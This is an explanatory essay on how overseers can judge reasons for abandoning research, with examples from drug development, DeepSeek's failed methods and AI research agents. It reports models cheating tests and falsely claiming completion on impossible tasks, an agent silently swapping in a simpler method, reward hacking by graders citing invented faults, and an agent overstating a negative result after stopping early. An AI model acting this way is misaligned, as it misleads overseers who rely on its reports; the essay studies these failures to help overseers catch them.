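# Checking the reasons given for abandoning a line of research

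## Why a reason for stopping is hard to check

A research line is a sustained effort to make one idea, or one family of methods, work on a stated problem. Many lines end without success because the people or AI systems doing the work decide to stop, and they usually give a reason. An overseer, who did not do the research, then has to judge that reason. The overseer may be a manager with a budget, a funder, a safety team, or another AI system that the organisation already trusts. The researchers watched the runs fail and know where they took shortcuts, while the overseer has a written account, perhaps some logs, and much less time.

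Reasons for stopping are mostly of four kinds. The first is an experiment that finds nothing. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium physicists then thought light travelled through, and found no sign of it. Within a generation physicists had given up the aether. The second is a failed replication. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a tabletop cell of heavy water gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Several large laboratories could not reproduce the heat, and most physicists dropped the subject. The third is an argument that success is impossible. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with compass and unmarked ruler can trisect every angle. The fourth is cost. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly dug particle accelerator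 in Texas, after its estimated cost had passed ten billion dollars, though nobody had shown that the machine would not work.

A negative result, such as Michelson and Morley's, means that an experiment or search did not find the effect or method it looked for. Wantzel's theorem is an infeasibility claim, which states that a method cannot reach a given goal, either at all or within a given budget. Unlike a negative result, an infeasibility claim also covers runs that nobody has made. A research report can move from "we did not get it to work" to "it does not work" in half a sentence, and readers easily miss the change.

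### One working example against every possible case

If a team claims that some method in a family reaches the goal, one working example proves it. The overseer can run the example on fresh data without needing to know how the team found it or how often they failed before.

The claim that no method in the family reaches the goal is true only if every method fails, including those nobody has thought of yet. The opposite claim, that some method reaches the goal, needs only one that works. A family with five design choices and four options for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 members, so a team that tried twenty has covered about 2 percent of them. If a choice is a continuous number, such as the size of the steps in which a model learns, nobody can list all the members.

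Counting the failed variants understates the evidence. If the twenty tested variants were the most promising ones, and all failed from the same well-understood cause, that is also evidence against nearby untested variants. But the reason for stopping then depends on an argument that the untested variants resemble the tested ones, and the overseer has to assess that argument as well as the runs.

A failed run may not show that a method fails even in the case tested, because mislabelled data, a coding error or too small a sample can produce the same null result as a method that does not work. Errors can also produce a false success, but that tends to be discovered when somebody else tries to use the result. Nobody has reason to use a failed result, so an error behind it is more likely to go unnoticed.

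A proof can rule out infinitely many methods at once by using a property they all share. For example, every length that can be constructed with a compass and unmarked ruler comes from solving a chain of quadratic equations, but trisecting a 60-degree angle requires the root of a cubic equation that no such chain can produce. This proof applies only to those tools. With two marks on the ruler, a geometer can trisect any angle using a method that goes back to Archimedes. Few claims of infeasibility in experimental research are backed by such a proof, and the limits of those claims are seldom as clear.

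### How a stop hides its own mistakes

A team can abandon a line of research that would have worked at an acceptable cost (a false stop) or continue one that will not (a false continuation). A false continuation becomes visible in time, as the team keeps spending and the result does not arrive. After a false stop, there is no later result to compare with the decision.

This is a case of what Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the selective labels problem (*The Selective Labels Problem*, 2017), in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour describes meeting the same problem as a consultant to a microlending company (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). D'Amour could check whether a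 borrower had defaulted when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there was no repayment record when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

An overseer who disagrees with a team's decision to continue a line of research will probably learn who was right, but one who disagrees with a decision to stop a line will not. A result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose the team stopped sixty of a hundred lines, and the overseer would have continued fifteen of those sixty. Continuing a line that fails counts as one unit of loss, and stopping a line that would have worked counts as ℓ units. If all fifteen lines would have failed, the overseer's judgement was 15 units worse than the team's. If all fifteen would have worked, it was 15ℓ units better. The record is consistent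 with both, so the uncertainty spans 15(1 + ℓ) units. If ℓ is 3, the overseer's judgement could be anywhere from 15 units worse to 45 units better. More data on the continued lines will not narrow that range unless the overseer assumes that the stopped lines resemble them. Outcomes for stopped lines would narrow it, but somebody has to produce them, for instance by reopening a few lines at random.

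The missing outcomes also bias what people believe about the ideas they dropped. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the "hot stove effect", in which learners avoid options that did badly at first. They therefore correct their overestimates but leave their underestimates uncorrected. In one example, an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The ten extra trials shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while the single extra trial shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Across many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative for 58.7 percent of them.

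Each learner in the example uses a reasonable method, taking the plain average of what they saw. Learners who use Bayes' rule do better, since their beliefs are right on average, but Denrell proves that most of them still end up too pessimistic when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed. A research group that gives each new idea two quick trials is in a similar position.

A mistaken decision to stop comes to light mainly when someone else continues the research. Harvard Gazette's *How a fishing expedition helped lead to GLP-1* (2025) recounts how drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 have transformed the treatment of obesity and diabetes. In 1996 Richard DiMarchi and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly applied for a patent on using such a drug to treat obesity. They received it in 2003, but Lilly did nothing with it. ConscienHealth (2025) reported a lecture in which DiMarchi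 listed the company's reasons: obesity was not a disease, there was no path to regulatory approval, nobody would take an injection for so benign a condition, and no drug would ever reduce body weight by more than the 5 percent or so that conventional drugs achieved.

The 5 percent ceiling is an infeasibility claim, and it was wrong. In the main obesity trial of semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, participants lost about 15 percent of their weight on average. If Novo Nordisk had stopped too, people might still believe in the ceiling. Even earlier, Pfizer had abandoned a compound that had lowered blood glucose in human trials. Jeffrey Flier of Harvard, quoted by quoththeraven in *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*, recalled that Pfizer stopped because it believed there would never be another injectable treatment for diabetes besides insulin, but nobody told him what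 that belief was based on.

The two errors harm different people. D'Amour points out that in the lending case, errors that show up in the data hurt the lender, while those that do not hurt the applicant. Likewise, a false continuation hurts the laboratory and its funders, who lose salaries, computing time and months of work, all of which appear in the accounts. A false stop mostly hurts people outside the laboratory, such as patients who go without the drug or researchers who avoid the method after reading that it cannot work. The laboratory also loses something, but its accounts do not record it. A manager who answers only for visible losses therefore has a reason to stop too early. Researchers whose reputations depend on the line have a reason to go on too long, so an overseer cannot know in advance which way a given decision is biased.

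### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now take up and drop ideas faster than any overseer can follow. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of five agents that worked for up to 48 hours on one fault in a small language model, such as deception or flattery of the user. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A team's best method came from roughly 150 attempts, each scored automatically on public benchmarks. When attempts can be scored this way, an overseer can judge the winning method by its score and largely ignore why the agents dropped the others.

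That does not help with the decision to drop an idea. In thirty of the runs, the agents started from an idea written down by an experienced human. Their instructions allowed them to abandon it if they had given it a fair try and another mechanism had clearly beaten it. The benchmark measured the models that the agents trained. No benchmark measured whether the try had been fair, which was a matter of judgement.

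Much research has no automatic test even for its successes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such research can contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even when nobody intends to deceive. It considers a plan to give AI agents a growing share of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The research must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that the agents doing the research are not scheming.

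The assessment can still be badly wrong, because it depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the world and weighing up many results that share the same assumptions. In a footnote, they add steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing, so deciding to stop is also such a task.

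Developers train agents partly on human approval, so agents learn to give some wrong answers that people mistakenly approve. Reviewers share the flaws in judgement that led to those approvals, so the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why agents' errors are harder to find than human ones. Agents make mistakes that no human would look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They produce more work than people can read, and people may be unable to understand some of their arguments. Because copies of one model share weights and training data, ten papers that agree may also be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

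In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, since an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Nobody does later work on an abandoned line of research, so a mistaken reason for stopping isn't exposed this way either. Even if five instances of one model each report that a method failed, they may all have made the same mistake in setting it up.

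On impossible coding tasks, models have often claimed success instead of reporting that the task was infeasible, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents generally give up too soon. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29 percent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both.

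Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), a year before the paper appeared. Carlsmith argues that a good deal of alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Agents could do that research first, and their results could then improve the methods for evaluating the rest. This is a strong objection when applied to the experiments behind a decision to stop, because a second team can rerun an experiment or inspect its code. It is weaker when applied to the step from those experiments to the conclusion that no method of this kind works. That step is closer to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where evaluation depends largely on people thinking the matter through and where Carlsmith expects the difficulties to be worse.

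### Three questions about a stated reason

An overseer who cannot redo the research can still ask separately whether the reason given is true, whether it justifies stopping, and whether it caused the stop. The answers can differ, as they did with Lilly's unused patent.

The claim that no drug would take off more than about 5 percent of body weight was false. Even if it had been true, it might not have justified stopping, since a drug that only equalled the existing ones could have been safer or helped patients for whom the others did nothing. The claim also may not have caused the decision, because DiMarchi lists three other reasons, any of which might have been enough. If a scientist had refuted the 5 percent ceiling in 1996, the company could still have left the patent unused.

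## Stating the reason as a claim that can be tested

The semaglutide trial could refute Lilly's claim of a 5 percent ceiling because the claim gave a number. If the company had written only that weight-loss drugs were not effective enough, no trial result would have contradicted it. Before an overseer asks whether a reason is true, somebody has to state it in a way that an observation could contradict. The researchers can do this best, since they know what they meant. The overseer should agree on the wording with them before looking for counterexamples, because otherwise they can answer each one by saying they meant something narrower.

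### The parts of the claim

"This cannot work because X" leaves out most of what a test needs. A full version names the family of methods it rules out, the task, the score that would count as success, the budget, the conditions (such as the model and the data), and the cause of the failure. Let *S*(*m*, *b*, *c*) be the average score that method *m* reaches on the task with budget *b* under conditions *c*. The claim is then that

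*S*(*m*, *b*, *c*) < τ for every *m* in *F*, every *b* up to *B* and every *c* in *C*,

where τ is the success threshold, *F* the family, *B* the largest budget considered and *C* the range of conditions. One method from *F* that reaches τ within that budget and those conditions refutes the claim. A method from outside *F* does not, however well it works.

As DiMarchi recalled it, Lilly's claim was that no drug could reduce body weight by more than about 5 percent. The claim specified no cause, conditions or limits, so it covered any dose taken for any length of time. Narrowing a claim can keep it true but make it a poor reason for stopping. If Lilly had meant only pills, the injected semaglutide would not have counted against the claim, but the claim would also have been a poor reason to leave an injectable drug undeveloped.

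When researchers say that a family of methods fails because of X, the overseer has more to test than if they say only that it fails. If X causes the failure, X should be present in the failed runs, and a variant without X should do better. Checking either of these usually takes less work than checking the whole claim. Naming the cause also narrows the set of methods the claim rules out, since a method that avoids X may work even if it shares a name with the ones that failed. Without a stated cause, the only support for the claim is the number and variety of things the researchers tried.

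### From one failed run to every possible method

Negative claims differ most in their scope. The table runs from the narrowest claim to the broadest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This run failed | Code and logs showing which method ran and how it scored | An error in the code, the data or the scoring |
| This recipe fails | Repeated runs with sensible settings, in a set-up that can detect success | Careful reruns of the same recipe that reach the threshold |
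| This family fails at this scale | Failures of the most promising and most varied members, or a cause that all members share | One member that works at the same scale |
| This family fails at any scale | Results at several scales, and a reason to expect the trend to continue | One member that works at a larger scale |
| No method can succeed | A proof, or an argument from the task itself | Any method that works |

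Even the narrowest claim can misidentify the method that was tested. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes an automated research system that tried to improve Graph WaveNet, a traffic forecasting model, by adding corrections to its predictions. The system's first candidate replaced Graph WaveNet instead, and its average error was 1.723, compared with 1.588 for the original. Concluding from this that corrections do not help would have been a mistake, because the system had not yet tested them. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the correction, and the final one reduced the error to 1.556.

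*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a similar substitution by a coding agent that ran into time limits. After completing 1 percent of the training steps for a new planning method, the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method. A poor score from the rewritten script would not have been evidence against the new method.

The traffic study also contains a negative claim with a suitable scope. Removing one filter from the design changed the error by 0.0019, or less than 0.12 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that the test gave little evidence that the filter helped under that protocol. They did not extend this conclusion to other data or filters.

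Going from a claim about one recipe to a claim about a family of methods is harder. One of Trehan and Chopra's four projects produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The detector looked for inconsistency among a model's answers to the same prompt, and the paper reported that better-aligned models can defeat it. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper, but reviewers objected that it tested only one, nonstandard variant of the method on few families of models. The paper's title claims that stronger alignment "can" break this kind of detection, and one good example is enough to support that. To show that stronger alignment always breaks it, the agents would have needed to test many more detectors.

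An overseer should send some claims back because no observation could contradict them. "This direction is not promising" doesn't say what result would count as promising. "It would never work at a reasonable cost" can't be tested until someone states a budget. Other claims reject a family of methods, but whenever a variant succeeds, the researchers narrow the definition to exclude it. People who want to continue can be just as vague, because no number of failures contradicts "some variant will work". The overseer can ask either side what result, from an experiment they could run, would make them withdraw the claim.

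A decision can stand even when the claim given for it is sent back. A manager may reasonably drop a line of research on a hunch that the money would do more good elsewhere. The record should then give that hunch as the reason, so that nobody later reads the decision as a finding that the method cannot work.

### An agent that ruled out every detector

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) document in detail a case of a claim that went beyond its evidence. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, separate credit for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then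 graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6 (a reject) and the other 1 (a strong reject).

The paper that scored 1 concerned TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows of a table as examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops, using the model, a labelled reference batch and an unlabelled new batch. The alarm had to stay silent when the change in the data was harmless. It also had to use something particular to this kind of model, so the agent had access to TabPFN's internal activations and gradients.

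The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within about fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting this negative result. By the end it had spent only about 40 percent of its credit, which may be relevant to why it stopped but not to whether its claim was true.

Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, called it a kind of "proof by example" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. He did not dispute the failures, and wrote that in his own experience these signals do not work either. He objected only to the conclusion about signals the agent had not tried. A reviewing subagent, which the agent used to criticise its drafts, had already pointed out that a null result over six hand-designed statistics does not establish that the model's internals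 offer no advantage.

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents generally answered such criticism by adding caveats. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for listing its limitations fully, but the paper's introduction still presented the sweeping claim as a main contribution. An overseer should therefore check the sentence the decision is based on, because a caveat elsewhere in the paper does not narrow the claim in that sentence.

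According to Nguyen's summary, the paper made two negative claims, and they need different evidence. One was that no detector can pick up a change in how labels depend on the inputs if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The agent created such changes by shifting every class label by one. A short argument shows that this claim is true of every detector that meets the task's terms. The detector receives only unlabelled inputs from the new batch, and those follow the same distribution whether or not the labels have changed, so it must raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

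The other claim was that when the inputs do change, a detector that uses the model's internals cannot beat one that ignores them. No such argument supports this, and the agent had only its experiments. At the scope of that evidence, the claim would read roughly as follows:

> Six hand-designed statistics based on TabPFN's internals, including its attention to the labelled examples, were no better at detecting lost accuracy than methods that ignore the internals. The tests used public data sets, mostly with artificial changes to the inputs. The agent rejected all six within about fourteen hours.

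This version gives no cause for the result, so it applies only to the six statistics. It is a good reason to stop working on them, but a weak one for abandoning the search for a detector with most of the time left, especially since the agent used data with real-world changes only in a final set of experiments.

In the other run, the agent studied whether adjusting a language model's weights can control its personality traits. It had hoped to show that the trained traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained, but dropped this aim after an early test found nothing. It then got the same negative result on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family. These tests covered more models but no other training recipes, and the agent was still using small sets of training text that it had written or generated itself. David Africa, one of the original authors, thought these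 data sets largely explained why the agent had failed to produce the harmful behaviours it was looking for.

To check whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did find a data set with real-world changes, and it recorded its hypotheses in advance. But it again ran experiments too small to settle the question and ended with a negative finding. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

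The evidence is thin in several ways. There were only five runs, including two pilots, on two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had reached no conclusion, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative one. These weaknesses weaken the scores more than they weaken the objection to the TabPFN claim, because any reader can see that a seventh signal might work even though six failed.

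Kirgis and colleagues conclude that today's frontier models cannot solve open-ended research questions that take weeks. They call their results early evidence and plan further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their evidence covers two questions and two models, so it supports a narrower claim about particular agents in mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

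### What DeepSeek ruled out

The Chinese company DeepSeek was more careful about scope in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a language model to reason by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries many answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. For reasoning problems, the reward came from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The paper's first version, from January 2025, included a section on two methods that had failed. It stated that these failures did not mean the methods could not produce effective reasoning models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, also records that both failures came early in DeepSeek's project.

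One method was the process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer took extra computing. The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go. It explores partial answers as branches of a tree, using a value model to estimate which branches are promising. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek limited the branching, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. A good value model also proved hard to train.

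Other wording was less careful. The section claimed that a learned process reward model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, which covers every such model at any scale. It also claimed that the method's limitations "may" hinder its success, which no result could contradict. The most useful claim was that in DeepSeek's own experiments, the benefits of process rewards were small compared with the extra computing they needed. This claim specifies a family, a task and the extra computing, so an overseer would only need to ask for the figures to check it.

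Because DeepSeek gave causes, others could see what to change. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) put tree search into training without relying on a learned value model. An automatic check marks each finished solution right or wrong, and the algorithm passes that mark back along the branch that led to it. The resulting model averaged 62.95 percent on mathematics benchmarks and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training without the search. It had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and the full search ran only on hard problems to save computing. The result shows that tree search can work in training at some scale, which DeepSeek had not denied, but leaves open whether the method would have been worthwhile in a model as large as DeepSeek's.

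Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that tree search can bring only modest gains in language-model reasoning, even after a great deal of searching. They trace this to the count of past visits that the algorithm uses to decide where to explore next. Replacing that count with a learned one, in both training and use, raised accuracy by 4.96 percentage points on a model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.37 points on one with 4 billion. At these sizes, then, part of the problem came from the standard algorithm rather than from tree search in general.

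DeepSeek itself later returned to rewarding the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and used its grades to reward a second model that wrote them. The grader judged whole proofs, so nobody had to define a step. At first, it could get the full reward in training by giving a bad proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist. The team trained a third model to check that the faults were real, and the average quality rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human experts entirely. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

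The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as a reason to avoid learned reward models of any kind in reasoning tasks. The later work shows that reward hacking can be managed in at least one such task. It does not overturn the earlier result on process reward models, because a grader of whole proofs is not a process reward model in DeepSeek's sense.

Rewards for individual steps are also used again in training agents, where each action and the response to it form a natural step. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) reports that adding them to the reward for the final outcome helps in long tasks, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model trained with both kinds of feedback. Reward hacking remains a concern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, warns that step scorers trained without outside checks tend to reward steps that look plausible over steps that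 are correct. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that these scorers often rely on shallow cues. DeepSeek may well have been right to stop when it did, since it built a strong model without either method, but its disclaimer meant that others had no reason to treat that decision as a general judgment of the methods.

### Claims that nobody has tested something

Researchers also drop ideas because nobody has made them work, or start on ideas because nobody has tested them. Both reasons are negative claims about the whole literature, so a single paper can refute either one.

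Wang and colleagues examined a claim of this kind while auditing four automated research systems. One system, AI-Scientist-v2, was working on neural networks that solve physical equations. It claimed that earlier methods had not separately tested whether a set of functions derived from the equation and its boundary conditions would be enough. The archive held the abstracts of four related papers. An automated audit and a human review both found the claim unverifiable, because a test's absence from an abstract is no evidence that it was never run. Authors usually report such tests in the body of a paper, if at all.

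The audit distinguishes unverifiable claims from "drifted" ones, which the evidence contradicts. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model with web access recheck all 198 claims that the first audit had left unverifiable. It found support for 135, classed 35 as drifted and could not resolve the other 28. An overseer therefore does better to ask for the missing records than to assume an unverifiable claim is true or false, since rejecting all 198 would have been wrong in most cases and accepting them all would have let through at least 35 errors.

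A claim about the literature can be tested if it lists the databases searched, the search terms, the date and the papers read in full. For example, "nobody has tested this" becomes "we searched these databases for these terms on this date, read these thirty papers in full and found no such test". The overseer can then rerun the search or read a few of the papers, and one overlooked test would show that the search was inadequate.

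Even a perfect search finds only what people have written down. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observed while working with GPT-5 Pro that mathematicians rarely publish explanations of why an obvious strategy fails. If an idea has no published tests, several laboratories may still have tried it and failed without reporting it. It is also possible that nobody has seriously attempted an idea with no published successes. Asking people who work on the problem is often the quickest way to find out. Trehan and Chopra did this before choosing which ideas to pursue, by contacting the researchers whose papers were behind each candidate.

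## Checking an experiment that found nothing

Even a narrow claim such as "this recipe fails" depends on a sound experiment. Without redoing the research, an overseer can check whether the code ran the recipe, whether the measurement was precise enough to show a gain, and whether the team tuned the new method as well as the old one. The quickest checks should come first, because calculating an experiment's noise is wasted effort if it ran the wrong code.

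### Did the code run the method?

The overseer starts by comparing the written description with the code and the logs, which show how many steps a run completed, with which settings, and whether it ended normally. Trehan and Chopra, whose agent replaced a new planning method with a standard one, call such substitutions "implementation drift" and list them among six recurring failures of research agents. Human authors' code can differ from their papers too. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a study of automated checks on research claims, agents ran the original code of a paper on a statistical test called MMD-FUSE. The paper states a value for the temperature setting that the released code does not use, a difference nobody could have found from the reported results.

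An experiment's code can run as described even when the experiment had little chance of finding an effect. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five studies that AI agents designed and carried out. A reviewer reran every first draft and reproduced its numbers. One of the studies, however, tested an adjustment where there was hardly anything for it to fix, so a null result was mostly to be expected. An overseer can often spot this problem by checking how much room for improvement the baseline left.

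### Running a case known to work

A positive control is a case known to work, run through the same set-up to check that the set-up can detect success. If the control fails too, the experiment gives no evidence about whether the new method works.

When a drug does no better than a placebo, regulators have long had to ask whether the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have detected its effect. International guidance from 2000, which the FDA publishes in the United States, recommends a trial with three groups, one given the new drug, one a placebo and one a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was able to detect an effect, and the new drug probably lacks an effect of that size. If neither beats the placebo, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works. This can happen even in well-run trials. In conditions such as depression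 and anxiety, drugs that doctors consider effective often fail to beat a placebo.

The guidance also points out that a team has more reason to run a careful trial when it hopes to show a difference than when it hopes to show no difference, because most mistakes hide differences. Researchers who already want to drop an idea likewise have less reason to be careful, so an overseer should not assume that they looked hard for their own mistakes.

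A new field may have no method known to work, but researchers can plant an effect in the data and check whether their system finds it. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which presents a system for finding meaningful features in DNA and RNA sequences, simulates outcomes that depend on five real features. The system should then rank those five at the top. Finding nothing in the real data is informative only if the system recovers a planted effect about as large as the one researchers are looking for, since a set-up that detects a gain of 20 points may still miss a gain of 1 point.

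The control also has to go through the same steps as the real test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports on a program that looks for simpler descriptions of physical systems, each made up of a few variables that predict their own future. On 24 artificial systems with a known simple description, the program's own proposals passed the tests in 17 cases. On a public collection of chaotic systems, it found no acceptable description beyond trivial ones. The 17 successes do not show that the chaotic systems lack simple descriptions, because the artificial systems were of a different type and the researchers had derived the simplified equations for them mathematically. For the chaotic systems, the program had to learn those equations from data, and the control never tested that step.

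### How much results vary between runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a different score. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured this variation on 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.2 percentage points on one language task, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on a third. An overseer therefore can't use the noise measured on one task as the figure for another, even for the same model and training recipe.

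Some random seeds give much worse results than others. Among 1,000 copies of a small image classifier trained with different seeds, the worst tenth scored at least 2 points below the median, and the worst scored 8 points below it. A team that tries a new method once has a fair chance of getting a bad seed and seeing a failure that would not happen again.

Error bars in a report may leave out the variation between training runs. A common way to calculate them is to keep the trained models fixed and resample only the test questions. Error bars calculated this way can show whether two particular trained models differ, but not whether the methods used to train them differ. In simulations with large differences between seeds, Knopov and Shvai found that nominal 95 percent intervals of this kind contained the true difference between methods only about 53 percent of the time. Adding more runs did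 not help. The overseer should check how many training runs are behind an error bar, since a test set of 10,000 questions cannot make up for having only one run.

### What effect the test could have found

Suppose a new method scores 0.4 points higher than the baseline on average, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The difference is not statistically significant, so the team reports that the method does not help. Whether this is a good reason to stop depends on how small an improvement the test could have detected.

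Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The smallest effect that a test detects with 80 percent power is usually taken to be 2.8 times the standard error, a rule that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies to its own null results. (A result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for a significant result to be 80 percent likely.) In this experiment, the smallest such effect is 2.24 points. If a gain of 1 point would make the method worth having, the test had only about a 24 percent chance of detecting it, so the team would probably have got the same null result with or without that gain.

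Human researchers often skip this step. According to figures cited in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), authors concluded that the effect was absent in 72 percent of the non-significant findings mentioned in abstracts of three leading psychology journals.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful effect. Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that researchers decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect of that size. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 1 point, the first checks whether the data rule out a gain of 1 point or more, and the second checks whether they rule out a loss of 1 point or more. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the team can call the methods equivalent within that margin.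 Both succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1. The interval is 90 percent because each test leaves 5 percent on its own side.

In the example, the interval is 0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.8, or from −0.9 to 1.7 points. A useful gain of 1 point is well inside it, so the experiment doesn't support stopping. With eight times as many seeds, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √8 to 0.28. If the average gain were still 0.4, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, which rules out a gain of 1 point. The method might still be slightly better than the baseline, but the team would have shown that it isn't better by enough to matter.

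The overseer needs only the upper end of the interval to decide whether to stop, since a method much worse than the baseline is no reason to continue. Both intervals are correct only if the standard error is known exactly. If the team estimated it from two seeds per method, the correct multiplier is about 2.92, and the first interval widens to between −1.9 and 2.7 points.

Knopov and Shvai began with a similar case from Knopov's own research. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores differed by 0.0056, within the 0.01 margin Knopov had chosen for equivalence, but the 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. In simulations of identical methods with the same amount of noise, two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3 percent of the time.

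To plan a better experiment, they use the approximation

*n* ≥ 2*s*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²,

where *n* is the number of runs per method, *s* the standard deviation between runs and δ the margin. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 1.282. Knopov's *s* was 0.0080, which gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples makes it 12. Because the margin appears squared, halving it to 0.005 raises the number to 45. These figures assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the 0.0056 that Knopov observed, showing equivalence within 0.01 would take about 42 runs per method.

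A team first needs a decent estimate of *s*, which two runs per method do not provide. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by new runs for the test. When they tried this on the 1,000 image classifiers, about two-thirds of the five-run pilots led to experiments that were too small. Replacing the pilot's noise estimate with a cautious upper bound raised the success rate from 66 to 80 percent at one of the two margins they tried, but it took more runs.

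Many reports give no margin chosen in advance. The overseer can still calculate the largest gain that the data allow, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or 1.7 points in the example with the larger standard error. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its null results as such bounds, so readers can apply their own thresholds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns against calling such a bound a finding of equivalence, because a team that has seen the data can always choose a margin that its result satisfies.

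### Was the method tuned as hard as its baseline?

Running more seeds does not help if every run uses bad settings. The FDA's guidance on drug trials describes the same problem in medicine, where a drug looks less effective because the trial used too low a dose. In machine learning, researchers have often spent years finding good settings for the baseline but tried only a few for the new method.

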